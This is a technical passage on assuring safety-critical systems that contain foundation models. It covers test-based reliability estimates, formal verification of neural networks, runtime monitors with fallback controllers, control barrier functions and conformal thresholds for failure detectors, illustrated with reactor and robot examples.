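Deliberately difficult tests are useful for finding unsafe systems. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track. It had 6 of the 14 driving skills they examined, and they found previously unknown unsafe situations. They estimated that it would crash about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. At that rate, even 1,000 miles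 of ordinary driving would have a 95% chance of producing at least one crash. Showing that a system is unsafe can therefore take far less testing than showing that it is safe.

### Counting earlier evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian methods let them state how confident they already are and update that confidence with the test results. But an optimistic starting assumption can determine the conclusion, especially when the tests contain no failures.

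Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a cautious version. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure probability is at or below a design goal ε. The method then assumes the least favourable distribution that fits this statement. After n failure-free tests, the confidence that the failure probability is no worse than p is at least about

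θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For the trip, suppose ε is 0.00005, a hundred times better than required. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the trip is this reliable needs about 150 failure-free tests for 95% confidence in a PFD of 0.005. An assessor who is only 10% confident needs about 1,040, more than the 598 from the simple formula. In the car example, Zhao and colleagues obtain 69 million and 476 million miles, compared with 275 million in the RAND study.

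The method can also be used to estimate how much testing an update needs. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million miles without a death and then receives new software. An assessor who is 99% sure that the new version is no worse needs about 19 million more miles. An assessor who is only 80% sure needs about 170 million, well over twice what the old version needed. *Chronos-2* and other downloadable models have an advantage here, since a plant can keep using the version it tested.

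*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies the conservative approach when an assessor doubts that successive tests are independent.

The Bayesian argument depends on justifying 90% confidence before the tests. Zhao and colleagues suggest using evidence from simple safety subsystems without machine learning, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify them conventionally. Comparable evidence is scarce for a foundation model on its own, and relying on a high benchmark score would reintroduce the benchmark's problems. The argument therefore helps most when the system's safety does not depend on the model.

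### Learning from a fleet

Evidence accumulates much faster across many copies of a system than from one. A company with forty reactors would see about four cooling losses a year, so 598 demands would take about 150 years instead of 6,000. The results can be pooled only if the reactors are similar enough to count as one population and all use the same version of the trip.

In September 2026, Waymo reported that its taxi fleet had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* puts the difference at 55 crashes, which implies that the taxis had about 3 such crashes and human drivers would have had about 58. If Waymo's human benchmark is right, chance cannot plausibly explain a gap this large.

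The evidence about deaths is much weaker. At the national rate in the RAND study, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance. Even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed. Clubic notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

A fleet-wide average can also hide differences between places. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. Their crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. In Austin it was 4% above the human rate, though the sample there was small.

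Fleet data are available only after a system is in use. Waymo describes its crash figures as retrospective validation and uses a separate process to decide whether its cars are ready. A factory installing its first humanoid robot can use this kind of evidence only if other factories have already taken the risk under similar conditions.

### Asking less of the model

Adding independent protection also reduces how much a company has to prove about the model. The limit for the reactor is 5 uncontrolled runaways in a million years. If a model controlled the cooling and nothing else stood between an error and a runaway, showing that the reactor met this limit would take about 600,000 failure-free years. With the relief valve and a SIL 3 trip that fails in 1 of 2,000 demands, the reactor can meet the limit even if the model loses the cooling once a year. About three years without a cooling loss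 at one plant would support a claim that the model meets that rate, and forty similar plants could collect the evidence in a month. The trip now needs stronger evidence, but engineers can build it from simple parts with long service records and test it in simulation.

This works only if the layers fail independently, which the company cannot establish by testing. To show that two layers fail together in no more than 1 of 2,000 demands, it would need about 6,000 joint tests, as many as for a single system with that PFD. Instead, it has to base its argument for independence on the design, which needs separate probes, valves and power supplies, and no connection through which the model could affect the trip.

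Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a way to make part of this argument more rigorous, which *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes as simple arithmetic once the architecture is right. They pair a complex channel with one so simple that it may contain no design faults at all. Even if any fault in the simple channel made it fail whenever the complex one did, the probability that both fail because of design faults would be at most

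P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel contains a fault)

If the complex channel fails in 1 of 10 demands and assessors estimate a 1% chance that the simple one contains a fault, the calculated chance that both fail on a given demand is 1 in 1,000. This figure excludes hardware failures such as worn valves, and a mistake in the shared specification could still defeat both channels. A program that compares a temperature with a fixed limit is simple enough that engineers can believe it may be free of faults. Nobody could reasonably believe this of a model with billions of parameters, so a foundation model could only be the complex channel.

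## Deciding what can be formally verified

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, which can cover every permitted case, including failures too rare to appear in any test. Engineers cannot yet verify whole foundation models of the size used in robots and control rooms, so a company has to decide which parts of its system it can verify and which it can only test.

### What a proof needs

A proof about a physical system needs a mathematical description of the system, a property precise enough to be true or false, and assumptions about the environment.

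The reactor's conventional trip is an easy case. Suppose its program reads the temperature once a second and closes the feed when the reading reaches 95 degrees. The property is that the program acts within the 60 seconds available after the cooling fails. The engineers assume that:

- the reactor is at 80 degrees or more when the cooling fails
- the temperature then rises by at least half a degree per second
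- the probe's error is at most 2 degrees.

After t seconds, the reading is at least 80 + 0.5t − 2, so it reaches 95 within 34 seconds. The program reacts within one more second. The trip therefore acts within 35 seconds for every starting temperature, rate of rise and probe error that the assumptions allow. The proof does not apply to a frozen probe, which violates the third assumption.

The proof is short because the program has only two cases, a reading below the limit and a reading at or above it. A neural network has far more. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. Each unit can be on or off, so 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifying neural networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

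### Verifying a tiny network by hand

Suppose a tiny network adjusts the reactor's cooling. Its input x is the number of degrees above the target, from 0 to 10. Its output y is the number of percentage points by which the cooling valve opens further. It has two ReLU units, a and b:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 5)

y = 2a − 2b

The engineers want to prove that y always lies between 0 and 12, so that the network never closes the valve while the reactor is too hot and never opens it too abruptly.

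They start by bounding each unit over the whole range of inputs. Unit a lies between 0 and 10, and b between 0 and 5, so the output lies between 2 × 0 − 2 × 5 = −10 and 2 × 10 − 2 × 0 = 20. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. The upper bound combines a = 10 with b = 0, although b is always 5 when a is 10.

The engineers then split the range at x = 5, where b switches on:

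- From 0 to 5, b is 0, so y = 2x, which lies between 0 and 10.
- From 5 to 10, y = 2x − 2(x − 5) = 10.

The output lies between 0 and 10 for every possible input, which proves the property.

Verification tools do the same with thousands of units. The best ones use sloping lines instead of fixed bounds, which preserves some of the dependence between units. They split the problem only where the bounds are too loose, because each split can double the number of cases. A tool can return a proof, a counterexample (an input that violates the property), or "unknown" if it runs out of time.

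### How large a network can the tools handle?

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest between such tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved about 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The problems included these:

| Application | Parameters | Property |
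|---|---|---|
| Small drone | 275 | The controller keeps the drone stable |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The network gives suitable turn advice in stated situations |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate stays within limits when sensor readings change |
| Power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | Voltages and power flows stay close to their permitted limits |
| Image recognition | Up to 138 million | Small changes to the pixels do not change the answer |

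Seven tools solved all 62 problems about aircraft parts. They found proofs for 45 and counterexamples for the other 17, so verification also exposes faults.

The result for the largest network is misleadingly favourable, because some of its 18 problems allowed only one pixel to change. The benchmark for vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with most foundation models, used two networks with about 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Its designers deliberately made both networks shallow and narrow, and the networks classified only about 60% of small test images correctly.

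OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters, is about 50 times as large as the largest network in the competition and 90,000 times as large as these transformers. Forecasting models are closer in size to the competition networks. Timestral's largest version has about 1.5 times as many parameters as the largest of them. Researchers have also begun to apply these methods to parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calculated guaranteed bounds for attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million parameters, but these bounds are still far from a guarantee about the text the model produces.

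A proof is also only as reliable as the tool that produces it. Eight of the 13 tools in VNN-COMP gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, although the winner did so only once. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Even a correct proof usually concerns the network's mathematics rather than the software that runs it, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that existing techniques cannot rule out faults in that software.

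### Networks in a control loop

A controller's output changes its next input, so a proof about a control loop also needs equations for the physical process. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a second competition for this harder task, with 12 benchmarks and four tools.

In one benchmark, a network sets a car's acceleration ten times a second. The car starts 79 to 100 metres behind another, at about 30 metres per second, and the car in front suddenly slows down. For the next five seconds, the gap has to stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds, a total of about 52 metres at the initial speed.

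A tool calculates every position and speed the cars could reach in the first tenth of a second. It treats these as the network's possible inputs, bounds the network's response, and repeats the calculation for each later step. All four tools proved the property in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds, though one simplified the network's timing. The proof doesn't cover anything after the first five seconds, a faulty distance sensor, or a third car that cuts in.

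The bounds can become looser at every step, so long sequences of decisions are hard to verify. To prove that a controller can balance a pole on a moving cart, a tool has to follow 500 decisions over ten seconds. Only CORA succeeded, after its developers shrank the range of starting conditions to 40% in each dimension. No tool solved the full spacecraft-docking benchmark, although its controller has only two layers of 256 units.

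Training a controller to tolerate uncertain inputs can make it easier to verify. For a robot that steers around an obstacle, the verification tool CORA took 2.3 seconds to verify a controller trained this way and 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained one.

None of the controllers had more than about a thousand units or more than 12 inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a proof for a camera-based robot would also need equations for how the image changes as the robot moves. One workaround is to train a second network that generates the image from a few numbers. VNN-COMP includes an aircraft-taxiing controller paired with such a network, which takes the aircraft's position and angle, plus two numbers that represent the surroundings. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which may not include a person on the taxiway.

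### The missing specification

Faster computers and better tools may make it possible to verify larger models, but engineers will still have to specify the property to prove. To prove that a vision model reports a pedestrian whenever one is present, for example, they would first have to define which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian. Nobody can write that definition, which is why developers train networks for the job.

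Researchers usually prove robustness. They take an image that the model classifies correctly and prove that the answer stays the same for all images that differ from it only slightly. This doesn't show whether the model is right about other images that nobody has labelled, and a model that misses a pedestrian in one image can also miss that pedestrian in every similar image.

The permitted differences are also small. In one VNN-COMP benchmark for indoor robots, the camera can move by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by 0.00025 degrees. Fei and colleagues included a tilt of 2 degrees in their robot tests, which is 8,000 times as large as that turn.

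Text poses a similar problem because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token instructions. A proof is feasible only if a rule describes the permitted inputs. Engineers could write such a rule for an assistant that accepts only commands of the form "set pump 3 to 40%", but not for one that answers open-ended questions.

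Size and specification are therefore separate obstacles, and they affect each kind of model differently:

| Model | Obstacle of size | Obstacle of specification |
|---|---|---|
| Small controller with numerical inputs | Often manageable | Small: engineers can state limits on temperature, distance or speed |
| Time-series foundation model | Large | Moderate: limits on the output are easy to state, but "a good forecast" is not |
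| Language model | Very large | Large, unless inputs and outputs follow a fixed format |
| Vision-language-action model (VLA) | Very large | Large: the important conditions concern objects, and the input is pixels |

### Verifying the parts around the model

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way around both obstacles. In its "assurance stack", a foundation model helps turn sensor data into an explicit description of the world, such as a list of objects with their positions and speeds. The model does not control the equipment directly, because other software makes decisions from that description. Engineers can write "stay 1.2 metres away from people" as a condition on such a list, but not on pixels.

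The stack combines this design with testing and verification. In operation, a layer based on the Simplex architecture can hand control to a simple verified controller. Verification concentrates on three things:

- **Contracts.** A contract lists what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. Engineers check that each component's guarantees meet the assumptions of the next.
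- **Interfaces.** Data have to keep their meaning when they pass between components, including their units, coordinates, time and uncertainty.
- **Transformations.** Software may have to convert "pedestrian, 40% probability" into a yes-or-no entry. Engineers check that the conversion cannot silently turn a possible pedestrian into an empty road.

If a supplier updates the model, engineers may only have to show that the new version meets the same contract and interface requirements. This could save a lot of work, but the proposal is a research agenda and does not include a trial of a complete system built this way.

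### A contract for a camera system

Suppose a factory robot arm must stop before anyone comes within its reach. A camera system containing a foundation model lists the people nearby and how far each person is from the edge of that reach. The figures below are illustrative.

The camera system's contract assumes that the lighting is between 200 and 1,000 lux and that the camera is within one degree of its calibrated angle. Under these conditions, it guarantees that:

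- the list includes everyone within 3 metres
- each distance is wrong by at most 0.2 metres
- the data are at most 0.15 seconds old
- the system reports "unknown" if it cannot confirm that the assumptions hold.

A conventional program checks the list every 0.05 seconds. It stops the arm if the status is "unknown" or anyone is closer than a set limit. The arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop, and the engineers assume that people approach at no more than 2 metres per second.

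In the worst case, the data are 0.15 seconds old, the next check is 0.05 seconds away, and the arm then needs 0.3 seconds to stop. A person can walk 1 metre in this half-second and may have been 0.2 metres closer than the list showed. The limit therefore has to be at least

0.2 + 2 × (0.15 + 0.05 + 0.3) = 1.2 metres

With this limit, nobody can reach the moving arm as long as the contract and the other assumptions hold. The proof is the same for any camera model, whatever its size.

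### Does the list match the world?

The first guarantee is the weak point. If the camera system leaves someone off the list, the program finds nobody nearby and the arm keeps moving. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this problem, using the example of a pedestrian missing from a scene graph, a map of objects and their relations. They point out that later reasoning can follow correctly from the graph and still be wrong about the world.

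Engineers cannot prove this guarantee from the camera data, because it concerns where people actually are. They have to test it against an independent measurement, such as a system that tracks markers on people's clothing. To support a claim that the camera system misses at most one person in 10,000 approaches, they would need about 30,000 representative approaches without a miss. If the arm doesn't stop when the camera system misses someone, proving the stopping program correct cannot make the whole system more reliable than the camera system.

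A better choice of description can narrow the gap. A laser scanner cannot recognise a person, but it can detect most solid objects within 1.2 metres. If the contract requires the list to include every such object, a simple program can compare the list with the scanner's readings and report "unknown" when they disagree. The scanner could also stop the arm by itself, so the foundation model would be useful mainly for recognising harmless objects, such as a parked trolley, so that the robot can keep working. Wrongly classifying an object as harmless would again be dangerous.

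For the reactor, the gap is smaller because the description consists of a few temperatures and flows, which several probes can measure independently.

The approach does not suit most current VLAs, because they produce no list that other software could check. Developers could divide the task between two models, which might reduce performance, or limit only the VLA's output, for example by capping the robot's speed. Verifying a speed limit is easy, but it does not show that the robot has noticed a person.

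### Code written by a model and checked by a program

A foundation model can also help during development without becoming part of the running system. The model writes a control program, and a conventional checker tries to prove that the program meets its specification. If the proof fails, the model receives the checker's output, often including a counterexample, and tries again. Engineers don't have to trust the model, because they accept only code that passes the check.

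Success rates depend on the task. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) describes Forge, a system that checks model-written code with three independent verifiers. All 15 runs produced fully verified code, after a median of two rounds. If the runs were representative, they would support a success rate of at least 82% with 95% confidence.

*ConVer* (2026) reports lower rates. In its system, language models write contracts for the parts of an existing program so that a checker can verify each part separately. The system was tested with three models, none of them among the most capable, and verified six or seven of 11 programs with recursion or difficult loops, depending on the model. It could not verify four of the programs with any of the models. On 24 complex programs, the success rate rose from 42% with the checker alone to 62% with the best of the models. A failed attempt wastes time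 but is not dangerous, because nobody has to use unverified code.

These results say little about control software in particular. Lu and colleagues describe research on foundation models for developing cyber-physical systems as limited.

A wrong specification is more dangerous than a failed proof. Suppose the reactor's specification requires the feed valve to be closed whenever the temperature is above 95 degrees. A program that always keeps the valve closed satisfies it. The engineers would notice this mistake on the first day, but they might not notice that the specification omits start-up or a failed probe. If a model writes both the program and the specification, the same misunderstanding can affect both, and the program will still pass the check. Engineers therefore need to review the specification themselves, and should write the most important requirements before they see the model's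 version.

### Will better theorem provers make verification cheap?

Many verification tasks, such as finding the intermediate facts that a proof about a program needs, still take a lot of skilled work. Current models can do more and more of this work. *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026) reports that Vijay Ganesh of the Georgia Institute of Technology described dramatic breakthroughs in mathematics from combining language models with proof software.

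VNN-COMP provides direct evidence that models can also help build verification tools. A team of two built the runner-up, vibecheck, using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code for two months. It solved 3,108 problems in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, and had no recorded wrong answers. It could also draw on the years of published research behind most of its rivals.

A company can therefore expect to verify more of its conventional software for the same money. For the reactor, good candidates are the trip logic, the unit conversions and the program that keeps a model's proposed setpoints within limits. Cheaper proofs may also make it worthwhile to re-verify this software after every change.

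Better provers help much less with the foundation model itself. They may find cleverer ways to bound a large network, but they cannot prove a false claim. Tests have shown that many VLAs fail when the camera moves or a few pixels stop working, so developers would have to improve those models before anyone could prove that they always tolerate such changes. At the seminar where Ganesh spoke, Lei Ma of the University of Tokyo argued that foundation models need statistical guarantees instead of the yes-or-no answers that suit traditional software.

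Provers also cannot establish facts about the plant. The proof for the reactor's trip assumes the probe is accurate to within 2 degrees, and only measurements on the real probe can show whether it still is.

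## Detecting errors in operation and falling back to a safe controller

Tests and proofs cannot rule out failures when a large model is in operation, so a company also has to limit the harm they cause. One way is to let the model act only while a simpler controller could still take over in time.

### The Simplex architecture

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a system with three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which of them runs the process. In a plant, the high-performance controller could be a foundation model, with the safe controller as the fallback.

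The monitor only has to confirm that the fallback could still keep the process safe after the model's command, not that the command is a good one. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, and a small verified program checks the order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow verified program sorts the list instead, so the final answer is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

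Checking a control command is harder because its correctness may be unclear until later, so the monitor checks the state the command would lead to. In Sha's practical example, the Boeing 777, the sophisticated main flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler controller, based on the older 747, can handle.

A process is recoverable if the fallback controller can keep it within its limits from then on, and this is true in only some of the permitted states. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall yet, but no braking can prevent the crash. A monitor that reacts only when the process breaks a limit is therefore too late. It has to switch to the fallback while the process is still recoverable.

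The safety argument then depends on the monitor and the fallback, which engineers can verify, rather than on the model. A supplier can update the model without invalidating the argument. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller, even with a monitor in place.

### When the reactor's monitor must switch

Suppose a model adjusts the cooling of a smaller reactor than the one in the earlier examples. The fallback controller opens the cooling valve fully. These figures are illustrative:

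- The temperature must never exceed 120 °C.
- Under the model's worst possible command, it rises by 0.5 °C per second.
- Full cooling takes 20 seconds to stop the rise.
- The monitor needs up to 4 seconds to detect the problem and switch.
- The probe may read up to 2 °C too low.

The temperature can rise for another 24 seconds, or 12 degrees, after it reaches the switching point, and it may already be 2 degrees higher than the reading. The monitor must therefore switch at

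120 − 0.5 × (4 + 20) − 2 = 106 °C

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the same idea in general terms. Engineers shrink the recoverable region by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long a time step lasts.

An engineer might want to avoid unnecessary switches by having a language model check first whether the rise is real. If the monitor waits up to 10 seconds for the answer, it has to start earlier:

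120 − 0.5 × (4 + 10 + 20) − 2 = 101 °C

If the reactor normally runs at 98 °C and fluctuates by up to 4 degrees, it never reaches 106 °C in normal operation but regularly passes 101 °C. The monitor would keep querying the language model, and the temperature could exceed the limit if the model wrongly classified the reactor as safe even once, so the safety argument would again depend on an unverified model.

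The assumed rate of rise matters even more than the waiting time. At 1 °C per second, the monitor without a language model would have to switch at 94 °C. Engineers should derive this rate from the chemistry and the equipment, because a model's past behavior doesn't show the worst command it could give.

### Variants of the architecture

The reactor's switching point is a boundary that engineers calculate in advance. For a robot with many joints, such boundaries are hard to calculate and often far too cautious. Hobbs and colleagues describe a monitor that instead simulates the fallback before accepting each command. It accepts the command only if the fallback could still bring the system to a known safe condition without breaking a limit on the way. This needs more computing power, and small errors in the simulation matter more the further ahead it runs.

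*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace proving in advance that the fallback controller is safe. If the fallback fails to produce a new safe plan, the system can follow the last plan that passed the check. But the check is reliable only if its equations describe the real machine well enough.

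Engineers also have to decide when to return control to the model. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the danger has passed, which can cause rapid switching between the two. A latched system keeps the fallback controller running until a further condition is met, such as ten minutes of stable temperature or an operator's approval.

A shield intervenes in individual actions instead of taking over completely. It might block any command to open the feed valve while the cooling pump is off, but let the model do everything else. Hobbs and colleagues note that researchers also use shields during training, to keep a system that learns by trial and error from trying dangerous actions. The assurance stack by Zheng and colleagues allows for both shields and switching.

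### Control barrier functions

Switching to the fallback can be abrupt, as in a car whose safety system can only brake at full force. A control barrier function allows gentler corrections. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed the method with cars as the intended application.

Engineers first choose a function h(x) that measures the safety margin in state x. It is positive inside the safe region, zero at its boundary and negative outside. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the condition that h must satisfy in every state:

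max over permitted u of ∇h(x)ᵀ[f(x) + B(x)u] ≥ −α(h(x))

Here u is the command, f(x) is how the system changes by itself, and B(x)u is the effect of the command. The expression after "of" is the rate at which the margin changes. The function α is zero when the margin is zero and increases with it. At least one available command must keep the margin from shrinking faster than the limit set by α. This limit decreases as the system approaches the boundary, where the margin may not shrink at all.

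A filter then replaces the model's command with the closest one that meets this requirement:

minimise ‖u − u_model‖² subject to ∇h(x)ᵀ[f(x) + B(x)u] ≥ −α(h(x))

If the model's command already meets it, the filter leaves the command unchanged.

Suppose a robot's gripper must stay at least 5 centimetres from a glass bottle. The margin h is the distance minus 5 centimetres, and the limit on approach speed, α(h), is 2h per second. The gripper may then approach at up to 40 centimetres per second when it is 25 centimetres away and 10 centimetres per second when it is 10 centimetres away. At 5 centimetres it may come no closer, but it can still move sideways to go round the bottle. In a test with a real robot, *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) applied such a filter to whole chunks of movements from a vision-language-action (VLA) model, and the robot went round a bottle and finished its task.

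The choice of α determines how early the filter intervenes. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes settings that range from damping movements early to acting only at the boundary.

The filter may also find no acceptable command. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that this can happen when the safety condition conflicts with actuator limits, for example if the gripper would have to brake harder than its motors can. In such cases, engineers often let the filter violate the condition at a penalty. The filter then always produces a command but no longer guarantees safety.

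A filter can also stop the robot from doing its task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) shows one that keeps a robot from spilling the contents of a bag but also prevents it from lifting the bag.

### Signs that a model is unreliable

The methods described so far monitor the process. Monitoring the model as well can give a warning before a bad command affects the temperature.

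The simplest methods are input checks like those for forecasting models. Hobbs and colleagues add "heartbeat" signals, which each component sends at regular intervals. If a heartbeat stops, the monitor treats the component as failed.

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs that differ from the data a model was trained or tested on. A program measures how far the current input, or the model's internal activity, lies from examples of normal operation. Good methods account for which values usually occur together. In the reactor, a high temperature and a closed feed valve may each be normal, but the combination may indicate trouble.

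But an unusual input does not always lead to an error. *SAFE* (2025) argues that treating every unfamiliar situation as a failure is too restrictive for VLAs, since companies want them to handle new tasks. It instead trains a small network on recordings of successful and failed runs to recognise approaching failure from a VLA's internal activity. The table shows the average AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5, for four combinations of VLA and simulated tasks. LogpZO is an out-of-distribution method.

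| Detector | Tasks used to train the detector | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LogpZO | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| SAFE, simpler version | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Learning from failures made little difference on familiar tasks but helped on new ones. It requires recordings of failures, which a plant may not have and may not be able to create safely.

### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Each of these detectors produces a score and needs a threshold above which the monitor reacts. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from recorded cases. It also works for forecasts, where the score is the size of the error.

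Suppose a time-series model forecasts the reactor's temperature one minute ahead, and the engineers accept that 1% of its errors will exceed the threshold. They proceed as follows:

1. They collect 999 forecasts that played no part in training and compare each with the measured temperature.
2. They sort the 999 errors from smallest to largest.
3. They calculate the position of the threshold, rounding up: k = (n + 1)(1 − e) = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, where n is the number of cases and e the accepted error rate.
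4. They use the 990th smallest error as the threshold. If it is 3 degrees, every new forecast gets a range of 3 degrees on either side.

The calculation works because a new error from the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 99% chance of being among the 990 smallest. This holds for any model, however large or badly trained, although a bad model will get a very wide range.

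Engineers set a failure detector's alarm threshold using the highest score from each of 999 successful runs, so that a new successful run has at most a 1% chance of causing a false alarm. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* that this guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that produced random scores would also satisfy it while missing nearly every failure.

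The method needs at least 99 cases for a 1% error rate and at least 999 for a 0.1% rate. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) used 19 successful runs per task and an error rate of 5%, which makes the threshold the highest of the 19 scores. With so few runs, one odd run could raise the threshold and hide real failures.

Foundation models have an advantage here because engineers can use most of a plant's data to set the threshold rather than to train the model. Achour, Bouher and colleagues (2025) found in *Foundation models for time series forecasting* that this made the forecast ranges more reliable than those of conventional models when data were scarce.

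### Why the guarantee fails when conditions change

The guarantee holds only if new cases are exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that their order carries no information. A change in the plant breaks this assumption.

Suppose 10% of the 999 forecasts come from start-ups, and the error exceeds 3 degrees in 10% of those but never in steady operation. The overall rate is then the promised 1%, but the rate during start-up, the most dangerous phase, is ten times higher. If the plant later restarts so often that half its forecasts come from start-ups, the overall rate rises to 5%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes the same problem when a system meets a larger share of difficult cases than the recordings contained.

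A sudden, unforeseen shift can be much worse, making the range miss the true value almost every time, according to *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026). *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied eight supply-chain prediction tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of true answers inside the predicted sets fell by less than 1% in some tasks and by more than 70% in others. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight, but the size of the detected shift was almost useless for predicting the size of the drop. An out-of-distribution alarm is therefore a reason to distrust the guarantee, but it doesn't show how far the share of correct predictions has fallen.

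Some methods adapt by giving more weight to recent errors or widening the predicted range after misses. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) found in experiments with artificial series that several of them restored the intended 90% coverage after an abrupt shift, while the standard method did not. This adaptation is useful for everyday forecasts, but much less so if the first miss can start a runaway or if a drifting probe distorts both the forecast and the measurement that should reveal the error.

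### How well do monitors work in tests?

Podolinsky and colleagues tested the guarantee directly in November 2026. They monitored NVIDIA's VLA GR00T N1.7 on simulated household tasks, using 14 splits of the data. One method used an ordinary conformal threshold. The other searched for a threshold that would both limit false alarms and catch a required share of failures before they happened. The table shows the number of splits in which each target was met.

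| Method and target | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal threshold: false alarms | 57% to 71% | At most 21% |
| Joint method: false alarms | 100% | 40% to 86% |
| Joint method: early detection | 100% | 57% to 90% |

The apparent violations of the conformal guarantee on familiar tasks are mostly due to chance. The guarantee is an average over many possible sets of recordings, and each split had only 66 to 90 successful runs for setting the threshold, so some thresholds inevitably came out too low. The much worse results on new tasks show the effect of distribution shift.

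The joint method did better partly because it returns no threshold when it finds none that meets both targets. This happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 splits, and the percentages above exclude those splits. For a company, finding this out before installation is much better than installing an unreliable monitor.

The detector was fast, adding about 0.1 milliseconds to each calculation, but it missed many failures. Averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, it gave a timely warning of 68% of failures on familiar tasks and 39% on tasks that needed an unfamiliar skill. On a real robot arm, the figures were 48% on familiar tasks and 26% on new ones.

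Training the detector for changed conditions helps somewhat. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added recordings with extra objects and reworded instructions to the SAFE detector's training data. On a real robot running the VLA π0, this raised the F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54. But a detector that always raised the alarm would have scored 0.73, because the robot failed in more than half of the runs. With another VLA, π0-FAST, the improved detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for always raising the alarm.

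False alarms can be very common on real robots. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), one comparison method flagged about 60% of successful runs. Even a much better monitor could produce mostly false alarms on a robot that seldom fails, as with detectors of rare equipment faults.

A monitor that checks a written rule did better in a simpler test. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) monitored a conventional pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Their rule required the detector to recognise any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke this rule 31 times, and the monitor detected 29 of these failures. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. With so few cases, the true detection rate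 could be between about 79% and 99%, and the false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%.

These detection rates are too low for a monitor to serve as a safety function by itself. A monitor that misses 2 of 31 failures has a probability of failure on demand of about 0.06, which is within the SIL 1 band at best. Such monitors can still make a model more useful if a simple limit, such as the 106 °C switching point, catches the failures they miss.

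### Processes without a quick safe state

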